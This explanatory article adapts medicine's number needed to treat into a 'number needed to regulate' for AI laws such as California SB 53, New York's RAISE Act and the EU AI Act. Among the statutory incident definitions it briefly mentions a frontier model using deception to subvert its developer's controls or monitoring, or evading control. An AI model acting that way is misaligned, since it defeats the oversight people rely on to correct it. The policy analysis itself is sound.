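# Quantitative metrics for evaluating AI governance interventions

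## What is being measured when a rule for AI is evaluated

Quantitative metrics for AI governance estimate what a governance intervention achieves. An intervention is a law, technical standard, company commitment or other measure meant to change how people build or use AI. Analysts borrow most of these metrics from medicine, forensic psychiatry, safety engineering and regulatory economics, older fields where people have long had to justify a precaution by the harm it prevents.

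A legislator considering an AI bill wants to know how much harm it will prevent and what it will cost. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*. The press calls all of these bills "AI legislation", but they concern deepfakes, biased decision-making software, rogue AI systems and much else. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to identify the harm before they choose the rule. Anyone measuring how much harm a rule prevents must likewise first specify which harm, how severe, and over what period.

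### From a filed document to a prevented harm

Three US states have adopted, in nearly the same words, a rule that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California adopted it first, in September 2025, through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they test their models for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they decide whether to release a model, and how they protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) from theft. They must then follow that framework. Frontier developers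 of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

A chain of four links runs from that duty to a catastrophe that never happens:

- **Activity.** The developer writes the framework and posts it.
- **Compliance.** The developer runs the tests and applies the safeguards that the framework describes.
- **Changed behaviour.** The developer does something it would not otherwise have done, such as holding a model back for a month or tightening access to the weights.
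- **Harm prevented.** Somebody who would have used the model to make a pathogen fails, or a thief who would have taken the weights does not get them.

A rule can succeed at any step and still fail at the next. A company can publish a framework and ignore it, follow a framework that only describes its existing practices, or add a new safeguard that would not have stopped any real attacker.

Companies' existing practices seriously complicate the evaluation of SB 53. In the findings that open the law, the California legislature wrote that major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. So if every covered company publishes a framework this year, the law's effect includes only the frameworks that would not have existed without it and any detail and reliability the others gained because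 of it.

Most of the numbers that these laws will generate measure activity or compliance. Counts of published frameworks, transparency reports issued with new models and risk summaries sent to the state measure activity. Illinois will add a compliance figure in 2028, when large developers must begin hiring an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The assessment of controls gives a partial view of behaviour, but the auditor does not have to estimate harm. Fines also measure compliance. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The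 violations are missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. A state could therefore record full publication, clean audits and no fines whether its law prevented a disaster or had no effect.

Incident reports come closer to measuring the harm a rule prevents, because some of them describe actual injuries. But they count harms that happened, and the harm prevented is the difference between that count and the number that would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. A fall in reports could come from safer models, less use, or companies not reporting incidents.

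*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policies to use. It would therefore be unfair to judge the law only by the catastrophes it averts. Disclosure is meant to ease a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. If this account is right, much of the law's benefit will come through other laws. An estimate for SB 53 alone would then miss that benefit, and adding up separate estimates for each law could count it twice. Legislators can still apply a harder test to a transparency law by asking whether anyone made a different decision because of the disclosures.

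*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group behind the state's approach, notes that evidence-based policy in medicine often gives priority to randomized trials, but argues that AI's scientific foundations are too immature for so narrow a standard. It would also accept evidence from modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison. This broader standard is sensible for deciding whether to act, but it leaves open how large the effect is, and evidence on whether these laws work is still limited.

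### Baseline risk and the two ways to state a reduction

Suppose that, for one year, 1,000 companies each run an AI agent that can make payments. A company suffers a serious harm if it loses more than $1 million through its agent during that year. Without a rule, 20 companies would suffer a serious harm, and with the rule, 15 would.

The **baseline risk** is the probability of the harm, per unit and per period, without the intervention. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2% per company per year. The risk under the rule is 1.5%. The **absolute risk reduction** is the difference between the two, 0.5 percentage points, which means five fewer harms a year for every 1,000 companies. The **relative risk reduction** is the share of the baseline risk that the rule removes: 0.5 divided by 2, or 25%. One equation ties the three together:

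absolute risk reduction = baseline risk × relative risk reduction

**Exposure** is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, and it is the denominator when risk is calculated. In the example it is 1,000 company-years, but an analyst could count payments instead. If each agent makes 100,000 payments a year, the exposure is 100 million payments, the baseline risk is 0.2 harms per million payments, and the absolute reduction is 0.05 per million. The relative reduction is still 25%. Exposure also changes over time, and for AI it can change quickly. If 2,000 companies run such agents the following year under the same rule and at the same risk, the number of harms will double from 15 to 30 even though the rule is working as well as before.

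The **counterfactual** is what would have happened to the same companies in the same period without the intervention. People often use the previous year's figure instead. Suppose 3% of companies suffered the harm in the year before the rule and 1.5% afterwards, but better models would have reduced the figure to 2% anyway. An official who compares only the before and after figures would conclude that the rule halved the risk, when it actually cut the risk by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%. The official would credit the rule with a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, three times the real effect of 0.5 points.

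"Halves the risk" is a poor summary of a rule's effect, even if it is true, because it leaves out how large the risk was to begin with. A rule that takes a risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 halves it, and so does a rule that takes a risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. Over a year and a million deployments, the first rule prevents 50,000 harms and the second prevents half of one, on average, so the absolute reductions differ by a factor of 100,000. One measure doctors use to deal with this problem is the number needed to treat, which is one divided by the absolute risk reduction. Here it is the number of deployments a rule must cover for a year to prevent one harm on average, which is 20 for the first rule and 2 million for the second.

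The same arithmetic shows how little a compliance rate reveals. Take some invented figures for a framework law:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Share of the baseline risk that comes from developers the law covers | 80% |
| Share of that risk that lies with developers who comply | 90% |
| Share of the compliant developers' risk where compliance changes behaviour | 25% |
| Share of the remaining risk that the changed behaviour removes | 30% |
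| **Relative risk reduction (the product of the four)** | **5.4%** |

The regulator in this example can truthfully announce 90% compliance. If it spends heavily on enforcement and reaches 100%, the relative risk reduction rises from 5.4% to 6%. With compliance still at 90%, doubling the share of cases in which compliance changes anything would raise the reduction to 10.8%, but the regulator could not learn that share from any of the filings described above. The coverage figure is also open to doubt, because the California legislature itself warned that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

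### What the laws count as serious

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "risk" more broadly, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. That definition suits a statute, but to calculate risk, an analyst has to separate the two by fixing a level of severity and then estimating the probability of reaching it. The main AI laws provide two very different levels.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Severity threshold |
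|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; high-risk duties start December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | Death of one person or serious harm to one person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |

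The three American laws attach their threshold to the term "catastrophic risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York now uses California's definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to both. To meet the definition, the harm must be large enough and must also come from a frontier model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. A model whose dosing error killed 200 patients would pass the casualty threshold but fall outside the definition, unless the case also involved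 one of those three things.

In New York and Illinois, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $2 billion would therefore not meet the property threshold.

The threshold of 50 people is a recent political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and New York's act also started at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An attack that seriously injured 70 people would not have counted as a "catastrophe" under the California draft but would under the enacted law, so the baseline risk of a "catastrophe" rose without any change in the world. Summaries can also change what counts. The Davis Wright Tremaine comparison gives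 California's threshold as "50+ deaths", which leaves out serious injuries.

All three statutes set an exact dollar figure for the severity of a catastrophic risk, but none specifies a probability. They require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which gives analysts no baseline risk to start from.

The incidents that developers must report are a different category again. A "critical safety incident" can be any of the following:

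- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

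A single injury is enough to qualify for two of these categories, and the deception category requires none. Beginning January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual anonymized, aggregated summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's summaries begin a year later, and the first from Illinois is due by January 1, 2029. A total of seven incidents could mean seven cases of model deception with no injuries, or it could include a mass-casualty attack. Unless the agencies break the total down by type, readers cannot use it to count serious harms at any single threshold.

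The EU's AI Act sets a far lower threshold than the American one, which requires at least 51 people dead or seriously injured. Under the Act, a single death that an AI system causes, even indirectly, is a "serious incident". So is an infringement of fundamental-rights law, even if no one is physically harmed. The Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and defines it without a casualty or dollar figure. Providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

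The Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices date from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, were due to start in August 2026. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, were due to start in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first set of duties to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. Its preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The delay gives evaluators more time to record how often these systems cause serious incidents before the duties begin, and that record could serve as a baseline.

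## The number needed to treat in medicine

Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) introduced the number needed to treat (NNT) in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* to give clinicians a practical measure of how much a treatment helps. They applied it to drugs for high blood pressure. According to *Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies*, they found that doctors had to treat 17 patients without organ damage from high blood pressure to spare one a complication, and 7 patients with such damage.

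Researchers usually reported a treatment's benefit in relative terms. *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) explained that a relative figure leaves out baseline risk, so doctors cannot tell from it when a drug would help a low-risk patient too little to justify its side effects and cost.

### One treatment at two levels of risk

Cook and Sackett's example comes from an overview of blood pressure trials, which they split into patients with moderately high and mildly high blood pressure. About 20% of the moderate patients who took a placebo would have a stroke within five years, compared with 12% of those who took the drugs. The absolute risk reduction is therefore 0.08. A doctor who treats N such patients for five years should expect N × 0.08 fewer strokes than if she had treated none of them. To prevent one stroke she needs N × 0.08 = 1, so N is 1 / 0.08, or 12.5, which Cook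 and Sackett round to 13. In general:

NNT = 1 / absolute risk reduction = 1 / (baseline risk × relative risk reduction)

The mild patients started from a risk of only 1.5%, which the drugs cut to 0.9%. Their absolute risk reduction is 0.006 and their NNT is 167. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, used the same data to compare the common measures of a treatment's effect:

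| Measure, over five years | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke without the drugs | 1.5% | 20% |
| Risk of stroke with the drugs | 0.9% | 12% |
| Relative risk (risk with the drugs ÷ risk without) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Relative risk reduction | 40% | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Chance of avoiding a stroke with the drugs ÷ chance without | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.6 points | 8 points |
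| NNT | 167 | 13 |

The odds of a stroke are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without treatment. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when the outcome is rare, but not when it is common. Epidemiologists use it often, but Cook and Sackett set it aside as unhelpful for clinical decisions.

Relative measures also depend on which outcome the analyst counts. The drugs cut the moderate patients' risk of stroke by 40%, but they raise the share who stay free of stroke by only 10%, from 80% to 88%. The absolute difference is 8 percentage points either way.

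Relative measures are convenient because a treatment's relative risk reduction often stays roughly constant across patients at different levels of risk. A doctor can therefore apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from that of the people in the trial. Cook and Sackett based a shortcut for ward rounds on this. If the patient's baseline risk is *f* times that of the trial patients, the doctor divides the trial's NNT by *f*. A patient at half the moderate group's risk has an NNT of 12.5 / 0.5, or 25. The shortcut fails if the treatment works proportionally better or worse in people at low risk, and a doctor who has only the trial's overall result cannot check that.

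An NNT of 13 can suggest that the other 12 patients all had strokes anyway, or that none of them did. Of 100 moderate patients who take the drugs for five years, 80 would not have had a stroke in any case, 12 have one despite the drugs, and 8 avoid one because of them. So 92 of the 100 take pills for five years and get no protection from stroke in return. (This breakdown assumes that the drugs never cause a stroke.)

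### Number needed to harm

The same calculation applies to the harm treatments cause. The **number needed to harm** (NNH) is one divided by the increase in the risk of a side effect. It is the number of patients a doctor must treat, on average, to cause one additional case. Researchers in other fields have adapted the measure, including as the number needed to screen and, in forensic psychiatry, the number needed to detain.

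Dividing the number needed to harm by the number needed to treat gives the number of bad outcomes a treatment prevents for each one it causes. Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, cites pooled trials of low-dose aspirin in patients who had already had a stroke, a heart attack or a similar condition. Aspirin prevented one death for every 67 patients treated and caused one nonfatal bleed in the stomach or intestines for every 100. The ratio is about 1.5, so aspirin prevented roughly three deaths for every two bleeds it caused.

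The ratio of NNH to NNT doesn't account for the severity of events. Saver and Lewis (2019), in *Number Needed to Treat*, imagine a drug with an NNT of 5 for fatal heart failure and an NNH of 3 for a mild, passing headache. The ratio is 0.6 because the drug causes headaches more often than it prevents deaths, yet almost anyone would take it. To account for severity, someone has to decide how many headaches are as bad as one death and multiply the ratio by that number.

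The same kind of judgement determines how high an NNT can be before a treatment stops being worthwhile. *Risk Threshold for Starting Low Dose Aspirin in Pregnancy to Prevent Preeclampsia* describes a "threshold NNT", proposed by Sinclair and colleagues in 2001, as the largest number of patients a clinician would be willing to treat to prevent one bad outcome. Suppose that preventing a stroke is worth $50,000 and that five years of blood pressure drugs cost $500 per patient, including side effects. The threshold NNT is then 100, so the drugs are worth giving to patients with moderate hypertension, whose NNT is 13, but not to those with mild hypertension, whose NNT is 167.

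### Whose risk, and for how long

The number needed to treat (NNT) depends as much on who took the drug, what the control group got, and how long the researchers followed everyone as it does on the drug itself, though doctors often talk about "the NNT of statins" as if it were a property of the drug. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, object even to the ordinary sentence "50 patients need to be treated to prevent one adverse outcome", though they admit that this might seem fastidious. Their longer version is roughly that if 50 patients at the same risk as those in the study took the treatment for the same length of time, on average one fewer would have the bad outcome than among 50 who got what the control group got.

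Baseline risk matters when comparing NNTs. In Root and Smeeth's example, statins reduce the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 20%, whatever the patient's baseline risk. Over ten years, that gives an NNT of 500 for people who start with a 1% risk and 25 for people who start with a 20% risk. If one company tested a statin on the first group and a rival tested an identical pill on the second, the rival's pill would appear 20 times as good when judged by NNT.

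Averaging the NNTs of different groups also doesn't give the NNT of the combined group, as Colnet and colleagues point out. If half of a group were Cook and Sackett's mild patients and half were their moderate ones, the average of the two NNTs would be 90, but the true NNT would be 23. The correct method is to average the absolute risk reductions, which gives 4.3 percentage points, and take the reciprocal. An analyst who has only a list of NNTs must first convert each one back to an absolute risk reduction.

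Time causes more trouble, and here many published NNTs are simply wrong. Patients join a trial on different dates, and some drop out, so researchers observe some of them for much longer than others. Suissa shows the consequences with an invented trial of two drugs, Fedom and Feclad, against a disease that causes liver failure in almost half of untreated patients within a year. Each drug and the placebo had 1,000 patients, but 60% of all the patients left observation before the year was up. Suissa then calculated the NNT for one year of treatment in three ways:

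| Method | Fedom | Feclad |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over the full year, adjusted for patients who left early (correct) | 6 | 77 |
| Liver failures divided by patients enrolled | 11 | 12 |
| Liver failures divided by total years of observation | 6 | 5 |

The correct method, Kaplan–Meier, estimates the risk at each point in time among the patients still under observation and then combines those risks. It gives a one-year risk of 45.4% on placebo and 44.1% on Feclad, a difference of 1.3 points. The raw counts, 324 failures on placebo and 238 on Feclad, suggest a difference of 8.6 points. These figures fit a drug that mostly delays liver failure. Many of the late failures happened after the patients had left the trial, so the raw counts exclude them. By the third method, Feclad even appears slightly better than Fedom. Even the correct NNT of 77 counts no benefit for a patient whose liver fails in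 month eleven instead of month two, although that patient has gained nine months.

Suissa found the same mistakes in real trials. One trial of very elderly patients with high blood pressure reported an NNT of 94 to prevent one stroke over two years, when the correct figure was 63. An analysis of 22 trials of tiotropium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, reported an NNT of 16 "over one year", although the trials lasted from 3 to 48 months. The NNT was 72 in the three-month trials, 15 in the one-year trials and 250 in the 48-month trials. It is probably higher in the 48-month trials than in the one-year trials because most patients will have at least one flare-up in four years whatever they take. The calculation counts only whether a patient had any flare-ups, so it would not register a drop from six to three.

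That last problem arises because an NNT requires a yes-or-no outcome. For pain, blood pressure or anything else that varies by degree, researchers must choose a cut-off and count the patients who cross it. *Estimating the number needed to treat from continuous outcomes* (Froud, Eldridge and colleagues, 2009) does this with the results of a back pain trial. A different cut-off gives a different NNT, just as moving California's casualty threshold from 100 to 50 changes how many events count as catastrophes.

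### An interval that runs through infinity

Researchers normally report a trial's estimated effect with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that are compatible with the data. If the whole range shows a benefit, converting it to NNTs is easy. Saver and Lewis describe a trial in 500 heart bypass patients, in which adding a second anti-clotting drug to aspirin lowered by 12.2 percentage points (interval 5.2 to 19.2) the share of patients whose grafted veins became blocked. Taking the reciprocal of each figure gives an NNT of 8, with an interval from 5 to 19.

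Root and Smeeth give an example in which the interval includes zero. In a trial of physiotherapy for sprained ankles, the proportion of patients who recovered well was 6 percentage points higher with physiotherapy, with an interval from -3 to 15. Physiotherapy might therefore help as many as 15 patients in 100, or it might set back as many as 3. The NNT is 1 / 0.06, or 16.7, and the same calculation turns the ends of the interval into -33.3 and 6.7. In the usual layout, the result would be 16.7 with an interval from -33.3 to 6.7, which does not contain 16.7.

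The number needed to treat (NNT) goes to infinity as the effect goes to zero, so its confidence interval splits in two when a trial can't rule out zero effect. At the favourable end of the physiotherapy trial's interval, treatment helps 15% of patients and the NNT is 6.7. As the benefit shrinks to zero, the NNT rises without limit. Past zero, physiotherapy does harm, and the number needed to harm (NNH) falls from infinity to 33.3. The interval therefore covers NNTs of 6.7 or more and NNHs of 33.3 or more, which meet at infinity, and few readers will make sense of that. Leaving the interval out is worse, because "an NNT of 17" then reads like a finding when the trial did not establish that physiotherapy works.

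### Patients helped and patients harmed

Suppose that 10% of patients die with a certain drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of the patients and kill a different tenth. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that a trial would give the same result in both cases, because it measures only the net effect:

average effect = share of patients helped - share of patients harmed

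The usual NNT is one divided by this net effect. It equals the number of patients a doctor must treat to save one only if the treatment harms nobody, a condition that Mueller and Pearl call **monotonicity**. The earlier breakdown of 100 blood pressure patients assumed monotonicity. If the drugs also caused some strokes, they would have to prevent more than 8 for the net reduction to be 8.

Mueller and Pearl use a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease to show how much this can matter. In a trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, a difference of 28 percentage points and an NNT of 3.6. The results for women are the same. Researchers then survey patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Among the men, 70% survived whether or not they took it.

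Together, the two studies show how many patients the drug saves and how many it kills, which the trial alone did not. Only 21% of men survive without the drug, but 70% survived when they chose for themselves whether to take it, so the drug must have saved at least 49%. It can't have saved more, because only 49% of men survive on the drug. Every man who survives on the drug would therefore have died without it, and the 21% who would have lived without the drug would die if they took it. For men, the drug saves about one patient in two and kills about one in five. The same method shows that it saves 28% of women and kills none. The NNT is 3.6 for both sexes, so a doctor who knew only that number would give men and women the same advice.

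Such a precise answer needs convenient data and strong assumptions. Mueller and Pearl assume that both studies are free of bias and that people respond to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial, and they concede that clinicians rarely rely on the second assumption. From the trial alone, they can say only that the men's true NNT lies between 2.0 and 3.6. The usual formula always gives the upper end of that range, so when a treatment harms some people, the standard NNT understates both its benefits and its harms.

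### How well people understand it

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), the largest synthesis of research on the question, found that people understood NNTs less well than absolute or relative risk reductions, although supporters of the NNT often argue that it is easier to grasp than a probability. Across the 35 studies it pooled, the differences were 0.42 standard deviations for absolute risk reductions and 0.73 for relative risk reductions, which are moderate to large for this kind of research. Studies that compared absolute with relative risk reductions directly found little or no difference in understanding. Patients and health professionals did about equally well.

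The same review found that relative risk reductions persuaded people more than absolute risk reductions or NNTs did, and made the benefit seem larger. That counts in favour of the NNT if the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. But people understood absolute risk reductions better than NNTs, and found them no more persuasive.

Zipkin and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence-based risk communication*, likewise concluded that NNTs can reduce patients' understanding, while absolute risks and visual aids can improve it. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarizes a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial, whatever its NNT. If people react the same way to NNTs of 10 and 400, the number isn't informing their decision.

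One likely reason is that a larger NNT means a smaller benefit. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher et al., 2025) found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as "4 in 100" than from rates such as "1 in 25". Most of the other evidence it reviewed on how formats affect understanding was weak or insufficient.

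The health policy blog The Incidental Economist has disputed how much these reviews prove. Its post *In defense of the NNT* examines the studies that the Cochrane and Zipkin reviews cite and finds them unconvincing. A critic had pointed to a survey in which only 42% of urologists said they understood the NNT and could explain it to others, and the post replies that the figure looks better beside the survey's other results. The blog retreated somewhat after a colleague reviewed the literature more fully. Its later post, *Do NNTs work?*, concludes that NNTs are useful for making the point that many treatments help surprisingly few people, but that only research can show whether people understand them well enough to make medical decisions. Root and Smeeth report that studies have not shown that doctors understand NNTs any better than absolute risk reductions.

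Nobody seems to know how well policymakers understand the NNT. The Cochrane review, whose search ended in October 2007, found no studies of policymakers.

### The case for dropping it and the case for keeping it

Murad, Falck-Ytter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The number needed to treat: it is time to bow out gracefully* that guideline writers, policymakers and the agencies that assess new treatments should stop using the NNT. They accept that it is simple to understand, although the evidence above is less favorable. Their two objections are that its confidence interval is broken and that NNTs make it hard to weigh benefits against harms.

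Figures from Saver and Lewis illustrate the second objection. A treatment has an NNT of 25 for heart attacks, an NNT of 50 for strokes and an NNH of 33 for major bleeding. Few people could say at a glance whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Per 100 patients, the same results are 4 fewer heart attacks, 2 fewer strokes and 3 more major bleeds. Anyone can add and subtract these numbers, or count a stroke double if they think it is twice as bad as a bleed. A committee that starts from the NNTs has to convert them back into absolute risks first.

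Murad and colleagues are therefore right about committees. Anything a committee can calculate from an NNT is easier to calculate from the absolute risk reduction, which also has an ordinary confidence interval and can be averaged across groups. Mendes, Alves and Batel-Marques (2017), in *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*, suggest that the NNT could help regulators weigh benefits against risks, but regulators can also use the absolute risks for that.

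The best defence of the NNT limits it to explaining results to patients. *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes* accepts the mathematical objections as justified but argues that they lose their importance if doctors use the NNT only for this purpose and do their statistics with another measure. Saver and Lewis add that the NNT suits a patient, who will often make the decision only once and wants to know that "my chance of benefit is 1 in X", while a rate per hundred suits a doctor, who will make the same decision dozens of times. By that reasoning, a rate per hundred should also suit a legislator, whose rule may cover thousands of AI deployments.

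The NNT is still useful for showing that a large relative reduction can be a small absolute benefit. Treatment that "cuts strokes by 40%" sounds worthwhile for everyone with raised blood pressure, but patients whose blood pressure is only mildly raised may reconsider when told that 167 people must take the drugs for five years to prevent one stroke. The NNT is a fair summary as long as the absolute risks are reported with it. For Cook and Sackett's patients with mildly raised blood pressure, a full statement would be that over five years 15 in 1,000 have a stroke without the drugs and 9 in 1,000 with them, which is 6 fewer per 1,000, or one for every 167 people treated.

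## How many AI deployments must be regulated to prevent one serious harm

Nobody appears to have published a number needed to treat for an AI rule, under that name or any other, so the measure must be adapted from medicine. The adapted measure, here called the **number needed to regulate**, is how many AI deployments a rule must cover for a stated period, normally a year, to prevent one serious harm on average.

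Researchers have calculated this kind of figure for a type of gun law. In 21 US states and the District of Columbia, a civil court can temporarily restrict gun access for someone it finds to be in imminent danger of harming themselves or others. Earlier estimates suggested that 10 of these orders prevent one suicide. In 2024 researchers put the figure for Connecticut at 22, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *About 1 in 20 Risk Protection Orders To Remove a Firearm Prevent a Suicide* (2024). The higher figure does not mean that the orders had become less effective. *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed* (2024) explains that the older number "depends critically on the counterfactual", which here is the number of people who would have died if no court had acted.

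For *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues matched 4,583 people under extreme risk protection orders to death records. They used the deaths and known fatality rates to estimate the number of suicide attempts, then compared the result with what they would have expected without the orders. Two methods gave estimates of 17 and 23 orders per suicide prevented, according to HealthDay's *Red Flag Laws Prevent Suicides* (2024). Among people with a documented suicide concern, the estimates were 13 and 18.

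These numbers are small because courts pick out people at high risk. The figure in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), 6 to 9 defendants detained per violent offence prevented, is small for the same reason. The number would also be small for an AI rule that covered only systems flagged as dangerous, if the flags were accurate. Swanson's team also had a count of orders, a record of deaths and established fatality rates, whereas analysts of AI rules mostly have to assume the equivalents.

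### From baseline risk to the number

The calculation needs four quantities:

- **p**, the baseline risk per deployment per year
- **e**, the share of that harm that the rule prevents where people follow it
- **a**, the share of deployments that comply
- **d**, displacement: the share of the prevented harm that moves to systems or places the rule does not reach

Suppose that 100,000 companies each deploy one AI product for a year, and that p is 1 in 2,000. Without a rule they cause 50 serious harms. If every company follows a rule that prevents 40% of them, there are 20 fewer, or one for every 5,000 deployments. If only half the companies comply, there are 10 fewer, or one for every 10,000. And if a fifth of the prevented harm moves elsewhere, perhaps because fraudsters switch to a model outside the regulator's jurisdiction, the net gain is 8 harms, or one for every 12,500 deployments. In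 general:

number needed to regulate = 1 / (p × e × a × (1 - d))

Changing p while holding everything else fixed gives:

| Baseline risk per deployment-year | Harms without the rule, per 100,000 | Harms prevented | Number needed to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 500 | 80 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 8 | 12,500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 125,000 |

If the risk, p, changes by a factor of 100, the number of deployments that must be regulated to prevent one serious harm changes by the same factor. Improving the rule has a much smaller effect. Full compliance, a safeguard that always works and no displacement would only reduce the number from 12,500 to 1/p, or 2,000, a factor of 6.25. Weakening the rule can have a larger effect, since the number grows without limit as the safeguard's effectiveness approaches zero, whatever p is. A committee could therefore improve its estimate more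 by learning whether the risk is closer to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 than by debating compliance.

If the committee can't find out the risk, it should average the possible risks rather than the numbers of deployments, as with groups of patients. Suppose it considers risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000 equally likely. Preventing one serious harm would require regulating 1,250 deployments at the higher risk and 125,000 at the lower, an average of about 63,000. But the average risk is about 1 in 396, which gives 2,475 deployments. The higher risk accounts for 99% of the harm the committee can expect the rule to prevent.

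The closest thing to this formula in the AI literature comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, who write the expected loss from one automated decision as:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity

Multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that a failure causes harm gives a baseline risk per decision, rather than per year. Separating the two probabilities is useful because different rules affect different ones. Mandatory testing should make failures rarer, while human approval or a kill switch should stop more failures from causing harm. This approach fits misuse less well, since a model that helps a criminal may be doing exactly what its user asked.

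Their main example shows how easily p can be misestimated. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a software release reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah set that loss equal to P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that the firm's releases had about a 98% chance of failing. But $440 million is what the firm lost when a release did fail, not its average loss over all releases. The loss that morning would have been the same if the chance of failure had been 1 in 1,000, so one accident shows little about p except that it is above zero. This mistake undermines their 90% estimate for better testing, which starts from the 98%. It doesn't affect their estimate that better oversight would have cut expected losses by 83%, because that depends only on lowering P(harm given failure) from 0.9 to 0.15, although the 0.15 is an assumption.

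### Who complies, and what they did before

A regulator can count how many deployments comply, but the relevant number is often the change in compliance that the regulation causes. *Definition, Identification, and Estimation of the Direct and Indirect Number Needed to Treat* (Vancak and Sjölander, 2025) derives the number needed to treat (NNT) for a treatment that acts through an intermediate step, as a regulation acts through compliance. Under certain assumptions, the treatment's effect through that step is the change in the step multiplied by the step's effect on the outcome.

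For an AI rule, the intermediate step is usually a safeguard. If 30% of companies already used the safeguard and the rule raises that to 50%, then a is 20%, because only those companies adopted it in response to the rule. Suppose a deployment without the safeguard has a 1 in 2,000 risk of serious harm, and the safeguard removes 40% of that risk. The number needed to regulate is then 25,000, before accounting for any displacement. A regulator who counted every company in compliance would get 10,000.

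Multiplying in this way is also valid only if the safeguard does as much good, on average, in the companies that the rule brings into compliance as it would elsewhere. That is doubtful, because careful companies probably comply first. Suppose that half of all deployments belong to careful companies, with a baseline risk of 1 in 5,000, and half to careless ones, with a risk of 1 in 1,250. The average is still 1 in 2,000. If only the careful companies comply, the rule reaches 50% of deployments but only 20% of the risk, and the number of deployments that must be regulated to prevent one serious harm is again 25,000 instead of 10,000.

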